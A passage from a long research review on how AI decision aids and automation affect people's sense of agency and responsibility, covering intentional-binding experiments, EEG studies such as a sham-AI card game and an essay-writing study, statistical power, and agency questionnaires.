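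Didion and colleagues recommend that designers stop relying on users' intuitive feeling of control and build in pauses that make people consider their responsibility. A bank, for example, could ask the loan officer to confirm a refusal in her own words. The experiments did not test whether such pauses work.

### When binding and ratings diverge

Ratings and time estimates agreed in the flight simulator, but more recent experiments have found several other patterns, including a direct reversal. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked participants to stop a growing circle by pressing the space bar. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They played some rounds alone and others with a virtual partner called "Bobby". Bobby was a simple program that stopped the circle on 30 percent of the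 trials, and only once the circle was large. The researchers analysed only the trials on which the participant had acted.

Each press produced a tone, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants held down the space bar to reproduce that gap, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis included 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second. The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

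| Condition | Reproduced share of the gap, experiment 1 | Rated control, experiment 1 | Reproduced share of the gap, experiment 2 | Rated control, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 98% | 69 | 89% | 72 |
| Bobby only watching | – | – | 87% | 70 |
| Bobby able to act | 91% | 63 | 84% | 62 |

Participants rated their control lower when Bobby could act than when they played alone, but they reproduced shorter gaps, which would normally indicate a stronger feeling of agency. Both differences were significant in both experiments. Le and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when somebody else could also step in. They attribute the shorter gaps to choice, because participants with a partner chose to press when they could have left the circle to Bobby, while those playing alone had to press.

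The drop in rated control is better supported than the binding effect. In the second experiment, the drop was moderately large (d = 0.58) and appeared only when Bobby could act. The binding effects were small (d between 0.24 and 0.28). The Bayes factor for binding, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 2.3 in the first experiment and only 3 when the two experiments were pooled. Values between one third and 3 are conventionally considered inconclusive. The time estimates also do not show that Bobby's ability to act was what mattered, because the condition in which he only watched did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysed trials may not have been fully comparable either, because Bobby took over some of those on which participants waited longest.

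*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) studied military cadets who played drone operators. The cadets had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. They worked in turn without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. They reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI, while the indirect measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations. The two measures responded to different factors, so this isn't the same reversal as in the experiments with Bobby.

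The AI systems also influenced the cadets' decisions in difficult cases, so a stronger feeling of agency in those cases doesn't mean that the decision was more independent. Cadets felt less responsible with the conservative AI too, which suggests that they didn't only want someone to blame for an attack, since an aggressive AI would have served that purpose better.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, found a third pattern, in which rated agency fell sharply but average binding did not change. They seated 46 students in pairs, separated by a screen, and gave each a motorised arm that controlled a cursor. The students used the cursor to press one of two virtual buttons, heard a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. In some blocks each student had their own cursor. In others the pair shared a cursor midway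 between their hands, while the motors pulled their hands together. In a third kind of block the partner was a computer, which picked a button at random and drew the student's hand towards it.

On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated their agency at 2.6 when they chose a button freely on their own, 0.2 with a human partner and −2.2 when the computer dragged them to a button. For the 41 students in the analysis, estimates of the delay averaged about 495, 518 and 488 milliseconds, respectively. The true average was 500, and the differences between conditions were not significant (p = .30).

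In the human pairs, students who felt they had been pressing the button intentionally showed more binding than those who didn't (d = 0.82), and the partner who tended to lead the movement showed more than the one who followed. The same students did not differ significantly when they worked with the computer, so the first group did not simply tend to give short estimates.

Woolford and Suzuki infer that binding depends on how well people can predict the moment of the press. The computer moved smoothly and regularly, so students could tell when the button would go down even though they had not decided to press it. In human pairs, the leader could predict the moment better than the follower. Woolford and Suzuki use the same idea to explain why Grynszpan and colleagues found weaker binding with a machine than with a human partner in 2019. That machine sometimes gave way to the person, which may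 have made its timing harder to predict.

The averages may have been equal partly because of the procedure. Before every block after the first, the students did three trials alone and then learned the true delay. This was meant to stop their estimates from drifting, but it could also have reduced real differences between the conditions. When students worked with a partner, they overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, and such errors can cancel out in an average. This pattern suggests that they were less sure of the timing.

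### Agency, causality or expectation?

Scientists no longer agree that binding is a robust measure of the sense of agency, although Coyle and colleagues reported such agreement in 2012. The main objection, which Marc Buehner argued for that same year, is that binding may occur whenever people perceive one event as the cause of another, whether or not they intended anything. In an experiment Suzuki and other colleagues published in 2019, participants showed binding when they passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. Kirsch and colleagues reported in 2019 that binding varied with how likely the action was to cause the effect, but not with whether people intended it.

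The objection also applies to the original comparison between voluntary and involuntary movements. Someone who decides to press a button knows when the press is coming and expects the tone to follow, but someone whose finger is moved by a machine may do neither. The two situations differ in predictability and perceived cause as well as in intention, so any of the three could explain a difference in binding. A similar doubt applies to the stronger binding that Coyle and colleagues found for taps on the arm. A tap produces sensations in both the finger and the arm, and the brain might use the extra information to link the tap more closely to the beep.

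Defenders of the measure reply that researchers can control for these factors. Le and colleagues cite Scott and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that binding remains a valid marker of agency for voluntary actions if an experiment keeps the causal link between events constant. Results on coercion support this view. Caspar and colleagues found in 2016 that people who acted under orders showed less binding, even though they performed the action normally. Findings by Wiesing and Zimmermann also contradict the claim that involuntary movements produce as much binding as voluntary ones.

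The experiments on automation do not separate the two accounts. Each step of automation in the flight simulator reduced both the participant's influence over the manoeuvre and their choice, so both accounts predict weaker binding. Woolford and Suzuki's results favour prediction over intention, since the computer removed nearly all sense of intending the press without changing the average estimate. The experiments with Bobby suggest the opposite. After a participant pressed, the tone and the colour change followed in the same way with or without a partner, with no obvious difference in the causal link or in how predictable the colour change was. A purely causal account therefore has trouble explaining the extra binding. The effect was small, though, and a critic could reasonably wait for a replication before giving up the causal account.

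The measure also behaves irregularly, in ways that neither side predicts well. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), people in virtual reality pressed a button to light a bulb. They reported agency whether their avatar moved with them or stayed still, but showed binding only with the moving avatar, and only when the bulb lit after 200 milliseconds. In the flight simulator, automation affected the time estimates only at delays of 1.5 seconds or more. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) covers three studies in which the distance of an outcome seemed to affect how people perceived the interval, apparently for reasons unrelated to agency. It recommends replacing button presses with more natural tasks, such as steering or handling objects, and recording both ratings and performance. According to *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of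 sense of agency* (2026), it remains unclear whether interval estimation is a reliable measure.

When binding and ratings disagree, researchers often say that binding captures the feeling of agency and ratings capture the judgement of it. This may be true, but if every disagreement is explained this way and every agreement is taken as proof that binding works, no result could count against the measure. Bergström and colleagues (2022) raise the more basic doubt that the objective and subjective measures may not concern control in the same sense. A change in time estimates is therefore not enough to show that an AI system weakens users' feeling of agency. The experiment also has to keep the timing, the causal link and the mental work the same with and without the AI, and few experiments involving automation have done so.

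### Measuring agency where the decision forms

Even a perfect measure of the link between a press and a tone might miss what matters about a decision aid. The loan officer presses "decline" with her own finger, at a moment she chooses, and the screen confirms the refusal, but she may have decided to refuse because she read the AI's recommendation first. Kong, who co-wrote a 2024 paper that found no evidence for a specifically intentional form of binding, argues in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) that researchers have focused on whether people feel they control their movements and the effects of those movements, and have neglected whether people feel they made the decision. Kong calls this missing part decision-level agency, the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, even if no action follows.

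The idea rests on the claim that deciding is something a person does. People can choose an option, change their minds or decide to hold back without moving. Kong cites a 2021 experiment in which López-Sola and colleagues led participants to believe that either a movement or a particular thought had triggered a sound. Participants reported similar agency in both cases. If a thought can give people a sense of having done something, a decision might too.

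Kong distinguishes who pressed the button from who formed the intention, two questions that a single keypress combines. In Kong's view, generative AI makes this distinction more important because it can affect a decision while the person is still making it. A chatbot can suggest options, frame the trade-offs and, unlike a book or a printed table, adapt its next suggestion to the user's reply.

The proposal leads to two testable predictions. Strong suggestions from an AI should lower people's ratings of having originated and committed to a choice, without changing their sense of control over its consequences. To test this, Kong suggests having people commit silently to one of two options, with or without an AI's suggestion, and then rate whether the choice was theirs. Stimulation that disrupts the brain areas involved in forming intentions should have a similar effect. Kong presents no data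 for either prediction.

Some results suggest that timing measures are more sensitive to decisions than Kong's argument implies. Kong acknowledges that the coercion experiment is an exception, since orders weakened binding although the movements stayed the same. The flight simulator experiment may be another, since participants' time estimates differed depending on whether they had chosen the heading, although the final press was the same. In the experiment by Didion and colleagues, however, choosing a direction changed people's ratings but had no significant effect on binding.

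A harder problem is that Kong's main test relies on self-report. An officer can report feeling pushed only if she noticed the push. If the recommendation made a poor quarter more noticeable and a good one less so, she may sincerely report that the decision was hers, and her rating would not fall. Kong describes autonomy as both the experience of authorship and the actual capacity to form one's own intentions, but a rating measures only the experience.

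Researchers could deal with this by measuring influence separately. They might ask officers to judge similar files with no recommendation, with a recommendation to approve and with a recommendation to decline, and to rate after each file how far the decision was their own. If refusals rose and fell with the recommendations while the ratings stayed high, the AI would have changed the officers' decisions without their feeling it. The drone experiment with the cadets came close to this design, since it compared decisions made without AI and with two AI systems that had different tendencies.

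## Brain recordings and what small samples can show

To collect ratings or time estimates, a researcher has to interrupt the user. A loan officer who stops after every file to rate her control is no longer working normally, and intentional binding is so noisy that a usable average takes many trials. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* cites these drawbacks as reasons to try electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the brain's weak electrical signals. EEG records continuously without interrupting the user. If some feature of the signal tracked the sense of agency, researchers could see whether that feature changed when a recommendation appeared.

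In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) propose such a feature for people who think an AI is helping them. Their evidence comes from 27 participants and has several weaknesses that readers can check from the published numbers.

### A card game with a sham AI

Villa and colleagues first searched two databases of computing research for studies of agency in people using technology to improve their memory, attention or decisions. None of the 434 papers they screened qualified. The closest described a hat that uses sound and electrical stimulation to help its wearer fall asleep. They then included related fields, such as virtual reality and electrical muscle stimulation, and found 27 papers. Most of the studies that measured agency used questionnaires, often with a single question. Only two used an objective measure, including the 2012 work by Coyle and colleagues on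 intentional binding.

To help fill this gap, the researchers reanalysed EEG recordings from a risk-taking experiment that Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) had reported in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*. Participants played the Columbia Card Task, turning over cards one at a time. A winning card added 10 or 30 points, while a losing card subtracted 250 or 750 and ended the round. For 20 rounds, participants were told that a brain-computer interface was monitoring their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds that would sharpen their vision and help them pick better cards. For another 20, they were told the device was switched off. HIIT's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, a research institute's summary of the experiment, describes the supposed interface as AI-controlled.

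The AI was a sham, and the order of the cards was rigged. Asked afterwards, 14 participants said they had fully believed in the device, 11 had minor suspicions, one had disbelieved it and one gave no answer. The sham AI never recommended a card. Participants thought it was improving their own abilities, which makes it quite different from a program that advises a loan officer to refuse an application.

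Villa and colleagues calculated the power, or strength, of the EEG signal in two frequency bands: alpha (8 to 12 cycles per second) and low beta (12 to 15). Power was about 3 percent lower in both bands when people thought they were playing without AI help than when they thought they had it. The coefficients, in decibels, were −0.13 for alpha (p = .008) and −0.15 for low beta (p = .003). The researchers concluded that merely believing in AI assistance reduces the sense of agency.

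### From brain waves to agency

Villa and colleagues did not ask participants how much agency they felt. They say this was deliberate, because the question could have alerted participants to what the experiment was measuring. Their conclusion therefore depends entirely on earlier research linking alpha and low-beta power to agency.

The closest precedent is *Parieto-Occipital Alpha and Low-Beta EEG Power Reflect Sense of Agency* (Bu-Omer, Gofuku and colleagues, 2021). Fifteen students moved their fingers inside a box while watching their hand on a screen, where the image was delayed by up to one second. Alpha and low-beta power rose as the delay grew. The students rated their agency in a separate session, after the researchers had removed the electrodes, and these ratings fell as the delay grew. The statistical test related power to the delay, not to the ratings, so the signal could reflect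 the oddness of watching a delayed hand rather than the students' sense of agency. When the researchers separated the recordings into individual brain sources, the alpha sources that passed their test came from only six of the fifteen students.

*Brain Networks Responsible for Sense of Agency* (Kang et al., 2015) reports that alpha power dropped further when the 16 volunteers had better control of a virtual hand. In both experiments, higher alpha power went with less control.

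If this also holds for a card game, the coefficients fit Villa and colleagues' conclusion, because power was higher with the supposed AI. However, their paper is inconsistent about the direction. In the results section, power falls without assistance, but in part of the discussion it falls with assistance. The background section also reverses Bu-Omer and colleagues' finding, stating that agency goes with increased power. A reader who relied on only the discussion passage or only the background passage could conclude that the sham AI had strengthened people's sense of agency.

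Even with the direction of the alpha change settled, it may not reflect a change in the sense of agency. Earlier experiments reduced people's control and found that alpha power rose. Villa and colleagues instead inferred a weaker sense of agency from a rise in alpha power, but alpha power also changes with attention, mental load and fatigue. A player who thinks a machine is sharpening her vision may concentrate less on the cards, or may listen for sounds she has been told she cannot hear. In a study described in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract, 35 people did a colour-discrimination task with feedback that was sometimes designed to weaken their sense of agency. With that feedback, alpha and beta power dropped less than usual while they prepared for the task, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of reduced attention.

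Villa and colleagues recognise this problem and describe three precautions. They compared each participant with themselves, varied the order of the conditions, and used software to remove signals from sources such as eye movements and muscles. Varying the order evens out fatigue, but it cannot remove a change in attention caused by believing that an AI is helping. The software cannot remove it either, because attention is brain activity.

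In the same analysis, turning over a winning card rather than a losing one lowered alpha power by 1.38 decibels, more than ten times the difference between the AI conditions. Villa and colleagues suggest that winning reduces mental load or the need to adjust one's next action, and that it can also strengthen the feeling of having influenced events. If mental load can explain this effect, it can also explain the much smaller difference between the AI conditions.

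A stronger design would ask about agency and record the brain in the same trial. Bertoni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, with one expert user who controlled hand movements through electrodes implanted in the brain. After each movement, the participant answered yes or no to whether they had generated it. The phase (timing) of slow alpha waves just before the movement predicted the answers. Because the study had only one participant and the predictor was phase, not power, the result doesn't validate the measure that Villa and colleagues used.

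### Checking the statistics

The p-values are also open to question because the statistical model, as Villa and colleagues describe it, had terms for AI assistance and the card's outcome but none for the participant. Measurements from one person resemble each other, so a model that treats them all as independent can overstate the evidence. The researchers defend their sample size partly by citing its 1,080 trials, but these are 40 rounds from each of 27 people.

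Suppose that believing in AI help raises alpha power by 0.13 decibels on average, and that the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 27 people, the standard error, which is the typical chance error in the measured average, is then at least 0.5/√27, or 0.096, however many rounds each person plays. A measured average of 0.13 would give a p-value of about .19. The published standard error is 0.050, which would be right only if the standard deviation between people were 0.26 or less.

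Leaving participants out of the model can also make a p-value too large, because stable differences in alpha power between people then count as noise. The published figures therefore don't show the direction or size of the error. The dataset is open, so another researcher could check by fitting a model that includes participants.

The questionnaire has a simpler problem. Participants rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and Villa and colleagues tested each average against 3, which they call an indecisive value, although the middle of the scale is 4. The last column below shows the same tests against 4, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

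| Statement | Average | p against 3 (published) | p against 4 (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game was easy | 3.93 | .016 | .85 |
| The device made the task easier | 3.74 | .011 | .34 |
| It made the task more enjoyable | 3.56 | .146 | .25 |
| It made me more confident | 3.67 | .074 | .37 |
| It made me more efficient | 3.52 | .085 | .11 |
| It improved my performance | 4.11 | < .001 | .72 |
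| It improved my cognitive abilities | 3.93 | .004 | .82 |
| It has potential for future development | 4.37 | < .001 | .23 |

Five of the eight averages differ significantly from 3, but none differs significantly from 4. Villa and colleagues concluded that participants thought the device had helped them, and took this as a sign that the cover story had worked. The recalculated results don't support that conclusion. The 25 people who said they had believed in the device, fully or with minor suspicions, are better evidence that the cover story worked, although someone can believe a device works in general without thinking it helped much in this game.

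### How small an effect can a small study find?

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. It is unrelated to the power of an EEG signal. The table shows what several designs can achieve with the usual threshold of p = .05. For the within-subject designs, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. This equals the ordinary d if people's scores in the two conditions correlate at .5.

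| Design | True d needed for 80% power | Smallest observed d that is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 27 people, each in both conditions | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 200 people, each in both conditions | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 20 people in each of two groups | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 100 people in each of two groups | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 400 people in each of two groups | 0.20 | 0.14 |

An experiment like the one with the card game can reliably detect only medium or larger effects. If the true d were 0.2, such an experiment would have about a 17 percent chance of producing a significant result.

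The problem is worse when a study compares separate groups. If the true d is 0.24, the size of an effect in one study of how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI, a study with 20 people per group has about 12 percent power. The observed d must be at least 0.64 to be significant, which is 2.7 times the true value. The study will therefore either miss the effect or exaggerate its size.

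Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, explain that how far such a result can be trusted depends on power, on the odds that the hypothesis was true to begin with, and on bias. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. With 80 percent power, they will detect 16 of the true ones, and about 4 of the 80 false ones will reach significance by chance, so a fifth of their significant findings will be wrong. With 12 percent power, they will detect only two or three of the true ones but still get about 4 false positives, so more than 60 percent of their significant findings will be wrong.

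Low statistical power is common in brain research. Button and colleagues (2013) estimated that median power across 730 neuroscience studies was 21 percent. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the same studies and found large differences between subfields, which a single median does not show. Power was extremely low in studies from meta-analyses that had found no effect, where there may have been little or nothing to detect. A sceptic therefore needs to examine a study's design before dismissing it.

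### Exaggerated and wrong-signed estimates

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, imagine repeating a study many times with the same design and propose two calculations for the statistically significant results. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their direction, divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of those estimates that point the wrong way. With 80 percent power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and wrong signs almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become one when it falls below about 10 percent.

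In the example with 20 people per group and a true d of 0.24, the effect in significant results would be, on average, a little more than three times its true size. Around three or four in a hundred significant results would have the wrong sign, so a study might report that AI help strengthens people's sense of agency when the help actually weakens it.

Even a sample of thousands can be too small if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of nearly 3,000 participants, which found that 56 percent of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents (p = .015). The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so only a difference of at least 6.5 points could be significant. Yet research on births has mostly found differences of about 1 point or less between groups of parents, and rarely more than 2. If the true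 difference were 1 point, a significant result would have a 19 percent chance of being in the wrong direction and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average. If it were 0.1 points, the chance of being in the wrong direction would be 46 percent.

These calculations require a guess about the true effect that comes from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. For the EEG measure of agency, there is hardly any usable outside evidence, because the experiments with delayed or virtual hands were small and involved a different task.

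*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two calculations help less with designing or interpreting studies than their supporters think. It recommends instead testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum worth caring about, correcting published estimates for selection, or reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would have been significant. These critical effect sizes are in the right-hand column of the table above, and calculating them doesn't require assuming a true effect size.

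In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S* (2016), Gelman raises a different doubt, writing that he would not typically use these tools himself because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original paper recommended the calculations both before and after data collection. None of them disputes that selecting significant results from small studies inflates estimates, but they disagree about which number is best for warning readers of this.

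### Many outcomes, flexible analysis and borderline results

If an AI has no effect and a researcher tests one outcome at the .05 threshold, the chance of a false positive is 5 percent. With k independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 26 percent for six outcomes and 64 percent for twenty. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Villa and colleagues tested AI assistance in two frequency bands, so the corrected threshold would be .025, and both of their p-values are below it.

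Unreported choices are harder to correct for. Someone with the same EEG recordings could analyse either band, use the whole scalp or only the back of the head, include all cards or only winning ones, and keep or drop the participant who disbelieved the cover story, which makes 16 possible analyses. Even a researcher who runs only one of them may have picked it because the data looked promising. Villa and colleagues reduced this freedom by taking their frequency bands and electrodes from Kang and colleagues.

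Researchers often call a p-value of .06 "marginally significant" if they hoped for an effect and "not significant" if they didn't. Didion and colleagues took p = .059 to mean that there was no binding, but a team that had predicted longer time estimates might have reported the same number as support. A p-value of .04 deserves the same caution as one of .06, since the evidence is almost equally strong. If a study finds p = .05 and the true effect is exactly as large as the one it observed, an identical second study has only a 50 percent chance of reaching significance.

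A difference that is far from statistically significant can still be real. The card players' average rating for "It improved my performance" was 4.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.5 to 4.7, so the group may have been mildly sceptical about the device's effect, neutral, or mildly impressed. Concluding that they felt neutral would overstate the data almost as much as concluding that they felt helped.

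The same mistake can influence design advice. Villa and colleagues cite Coyle and colleagues' cursor experiment, where mild help had no significant effect, as a sign that people can receive some help without losing their sense of agency. With 24 participants, the experiment had 80 percent power only for effects of about d = 0.6 or larger, so it may have missed a modest reduction in the sense of agency.

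### Remedies and what they cost

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the planned analysis before collecting data. It makes selective reporting visible, because readers can compare the plan with the paper. A team that studies a new signal may not yet know which frequency band or time window matters, so it has to run an exploratory study first and then pay for a second one to confirm the result. Preregistering a study of 20 people also doesn't increase its statistical power.

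EEG researchers can reduce noise by recording more trials from each person or by recruiting more people. In a within-subject design, the standard error of the average change is:

SE = √[(variance between people + variance between trials / trials per person) / number of people]

Suppose again that individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels, and that noise alone gives the difference between one trial with the AI and one without it a standard deviation of 3 decibels. With 27 people and 20 trials in each condition, the standard error is 0.16. Doubling the number of trials lowers it to 0.13, and doubling the number of people lowers it to 0.11. Even with unlimited trials, it could not fall below 0.096. Extra trials are easier to add because the participant is already wearing the electrodes, but long sessions tire people, and fatigue affects alpha power. Each extra person needs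 an hour or more of laboratory time, and halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

A large sample does not make up for poor design or reporting. In June 2026, Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* described a study with 1,923 participants. Critics said that some of its statistics appeared mathematically impossible, that the bars in a chart did not match their labels, and that the title referred to executive function and cognitive harm although the study had measured neither. Its author attributed the chart to a rendering error and has since given the journal proof of ethics approval. The complaint about the title would also apply to the card game, because a larger sample would make the estimate of alpha power more precise but would not show that alpha power measures agency.

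Researchers can use an equivalence test to argue that AI help makes no important difference. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice, called the smallest effect size of interest, and then test whether the true effect lies between that value and its negative. They usually conclude that it does if the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls between the two limits. For example, a bank might decide that a drop of less than d = 0.2 in its officers' sense of agency does not justify redesigning the software. With 27 people each tested in both conditions, the interval would run from −0.33 to 0.33 even if the observed change were exactly zero, so the test could never show equivalence. With about 215 people, it would have an 80 percent chance of doing so if the true effect were zero. Whoever chooses 0.2 also has to defend it, and a regulator may choose a different value.

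Bayesian estimation combines the new data with a prior, which describes how plausible different effects were beforehand. Suppose a study with 20 people per group finds a d of 0.64. A researcher whose prior was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 would estimate the effect at about 0.25, with a 95 percent chance that it lies between −0.14 and 0.63. This corrects for much of the exaggeration. But if the prior's standard deviation were 0.5, the estimate would be 0.46. Because the prior strongly influences the estimate in a small study, researchers should report the results under several priors.

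Replication tests whether a result was a fluke, and it should use a larger sample than the original study because the original estimate is probably inflated. It costs at least as much as the first study and tends to bring the researcher less credit. Even a successful replication may not show whether the result applies to other populations. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* distinguishes obtaining consistent results on repeated observation (replicability) from applying them to a different population (generalizability). Villa and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists, and all of Bu-Omer and colleagues' volunteers were students at one university. Repeating either experiment with more students would provide little evidence about bank loan officers with twenty years' experience.

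Pooling several studies raises statistical power without requiring any one laboratory to recruit hundreds of people. It works best when the studies measure the same thing in the same way, but EEG studies of agency do not yet do this. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* notes that studies of the brain's electrical responses around an action vary widely in their tasks and measures of agency, and that some did not measure agency behaviourally at all. Pooling also carries over any bias in which results journals publish. If only the significant results of 20-person studies are published, their average will be precise but about three times too large.

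### Essays written with ChatGPT

The best-known EEG study of AI use, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), had 54 participants, twice as many as the card game, but split them into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with a large language model, one with a search engine and one without tools. EEG connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different electrodes is linked, was weakest in the language-model group and strongest in the group without tools. People who used the model also reported the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately. In a fourth session with 18 of the participants, those who had used the model wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The researchers warned of "potential cognitive costs". *Scientific American*, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain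 Activity?*, reported that other scientists cautioned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the paper, calculated that detecting a medium-sized effect with 95 percent power would take about 159 people. With the more usual 80 percent power, it would take about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part. A comparison between two groups of 18 has 80 percent power only if the true effect size (d) is at least 0.96. If the 18 people in the fourth session divided evenly into two groups of nine, a difference between the groups could be significant only if the observed d was at least 1.0. Some of the paper's analyses by essay topic used between two and four essays per group.

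The EEG analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, each apparently on a different pair of electrodes. With 1,000 tests, about 50 would be significant by chance if the tools made no difference and nobody corrected for the number of tests. Kosmyna and colleagues applied a correction, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which tests it covered. They also point out that a "significant connection" here means a connection that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections does not measure how active anyone's brain was. In the beta band, this count was higher for the language-model group than for the group without tools. As with alpha power in the card game, weaker connectivity could reflect shifts of attention, a different writing strategy or lower motivation.

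Another problem with the final session is that participants wrote about topics they had met before. Familiarity could have changed both their essays and their brain activity, and no group repeated a familiar topic with the same tool for comparison. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper also contradicts itself on one result from this session. In the results section, people who had switched away from the model quoted their essays more accurately than those who had switched to it, but in the discussion the result is reversed.

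The critics, Stanković and colleagues, also make a statistical mistake when they treat a nonsignificant result as a "null effect". In the test of quoting, the search-engine group did not differ significantly from the group without tools (p = 1), which they take to contradict the idea that more delegation causes more harm. But with 18 people per group, even identical averages would leave a confidence interval for d from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the search engine may have impaired people's memory of their essays, improved it or left it unchanged.

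The reports of ownership matter more to the question of agency than the EEG does. Stanković and colleagues argue that the interviews asked about perceived authorship, which is different from the "cognitive agency" that Kosmyna and colleagues discuss. Someone who pasted in paragraphs from a language model and then claimed less of the essay as her own may have been accurately describing her contribution, rather than reporting a further loss in her feeling of ownership. To separate the two, researchers could record how much of each essay the participant wrote and compare the ownership ratings of people who contributed equally with and without the model.

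## How responsible users say they feel

Most researchers who want to know whether an AI system makes people feel less responsible ask them directly. A questionnaire is cheap, can be given online to hundreds of people, and can cover the final decision, which timing measures hardly capture. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. A loan officer who wrongly refused the baker on the AI's advice might agree that she was in control, half agree that she caused the refusal, and deny that she is to blame for it.

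### How researchers build a scale

Participants usually rate how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 1 to 7. A measure with only one statement is quick, but misreading it changes the whole score. Averaging several statements on the same subject reduces some of this error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose AI help lowers officers' sense of control by a true d of 0.4. A measure with several statements and a reliability of 0.8 would show a d of about 0.36, while a single statement with a reliability of 0.5 would show about 0.28. A study using the single statement would need about 60 percent more people for the same statistical power.

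Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known questionnaire on agency in *The Sense of Agency Scale*. They wrote 36 statements, kept 13, and tested them on 236 students. Examples are "I am in full control of what I do" and "My actions just happen without my intention". The answers formed two clusters, which they called positive and negative agency, although they had expected all 13 statements to measure one thing. The two correlated at only −0.39, so someone who doesn't feel like "a remote controlled robot" may still not feel in full control.

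The scale's items concern a person's life in general. When 91 of the students answered it again two months later, their scores correlated at .78 for positive agency and .74 for negative agency. This stability makes the scale useful for comparing people but poorly suited to measuring how an afternoon of using an AI system affected someone. Scores also partly reflect people's philosophical views, since positive agency correlated at .49 with belief in free will.

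The similarly named Sense of Agency Rating Scale measures agency in one specific experience. Its creators designed it for hypnosis, but *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* gives a general version with ten statements. Some concern involuntariness ("I chose how to respond") and others effortlessness ("My experiences and actions occurred effortlessly"). Effortlessness may be a sign of altered agency under hypnosis, but it is ambiguous with a decision aid, since an officer may find a file effortless only because the software has already added up the accounts.

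Questionnaires on autonomy often draw on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of belonging) to be motivated. Deci and Ryan (1987), who developed the theory, describe autonomy as "an inner endorsement of one's actions" and point out that control over outcomes does not guarantee it. Many studies measure something narrower. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites the theory but uses two statements adapted from research on working conditions. One is "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". The other, scored in reverse, is that the options leave the person almost no decisions of their own. Both concern how much room a person has to decide. The officer who chose, after checking a year of results, to let the system sort routine applications could score low on them even though she fully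 endorses the arrangement.

### Responsibility, cause and autonomy in the drone experiment

*Give Me a Choice* and the 2026 paper by Faas and colleagues report the same drone experiment, with 274 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Give Me a Choice*, the earlier paper, covers autonomy and motivation, and the 2026 paper covers responsibility.

In each of the ten rounds, participants watched a 40-second video of the drone in flight and saw readings such as its altitude, battery level and wind speed. When something went wrong, they had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The simulated AI left six, four, two or one actions selectable, depending on the group. After each choice, participants explained their reasons and learned whether the drone had survived. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the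 AI never removed it. The researchers asked about responsibility only after the tenth round, in which the crash was unavoidable.

The questionnaire had separate items for ideas that people treat as the same in everyday speech, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", "I caused the drone to crash", "I felt like I was in control over the crash of the drone" and a question about how far participants were to blame. Neither paper analyses the answers on control and blame. For the other ratings, the published test statistics show how much of the variation in participants' rank order was due to the number of selectable actions. If that number had no effect, the share would average about 1 percent.

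| What participants rated | Share of variation due to the number of selectable actions |
|---|---|
| Their own responsibility for the crash | 36% |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 21% |
| Their autonomy, averaged over the experiment | 14% |
| Having understood or been able to foresee the crash | 7% |
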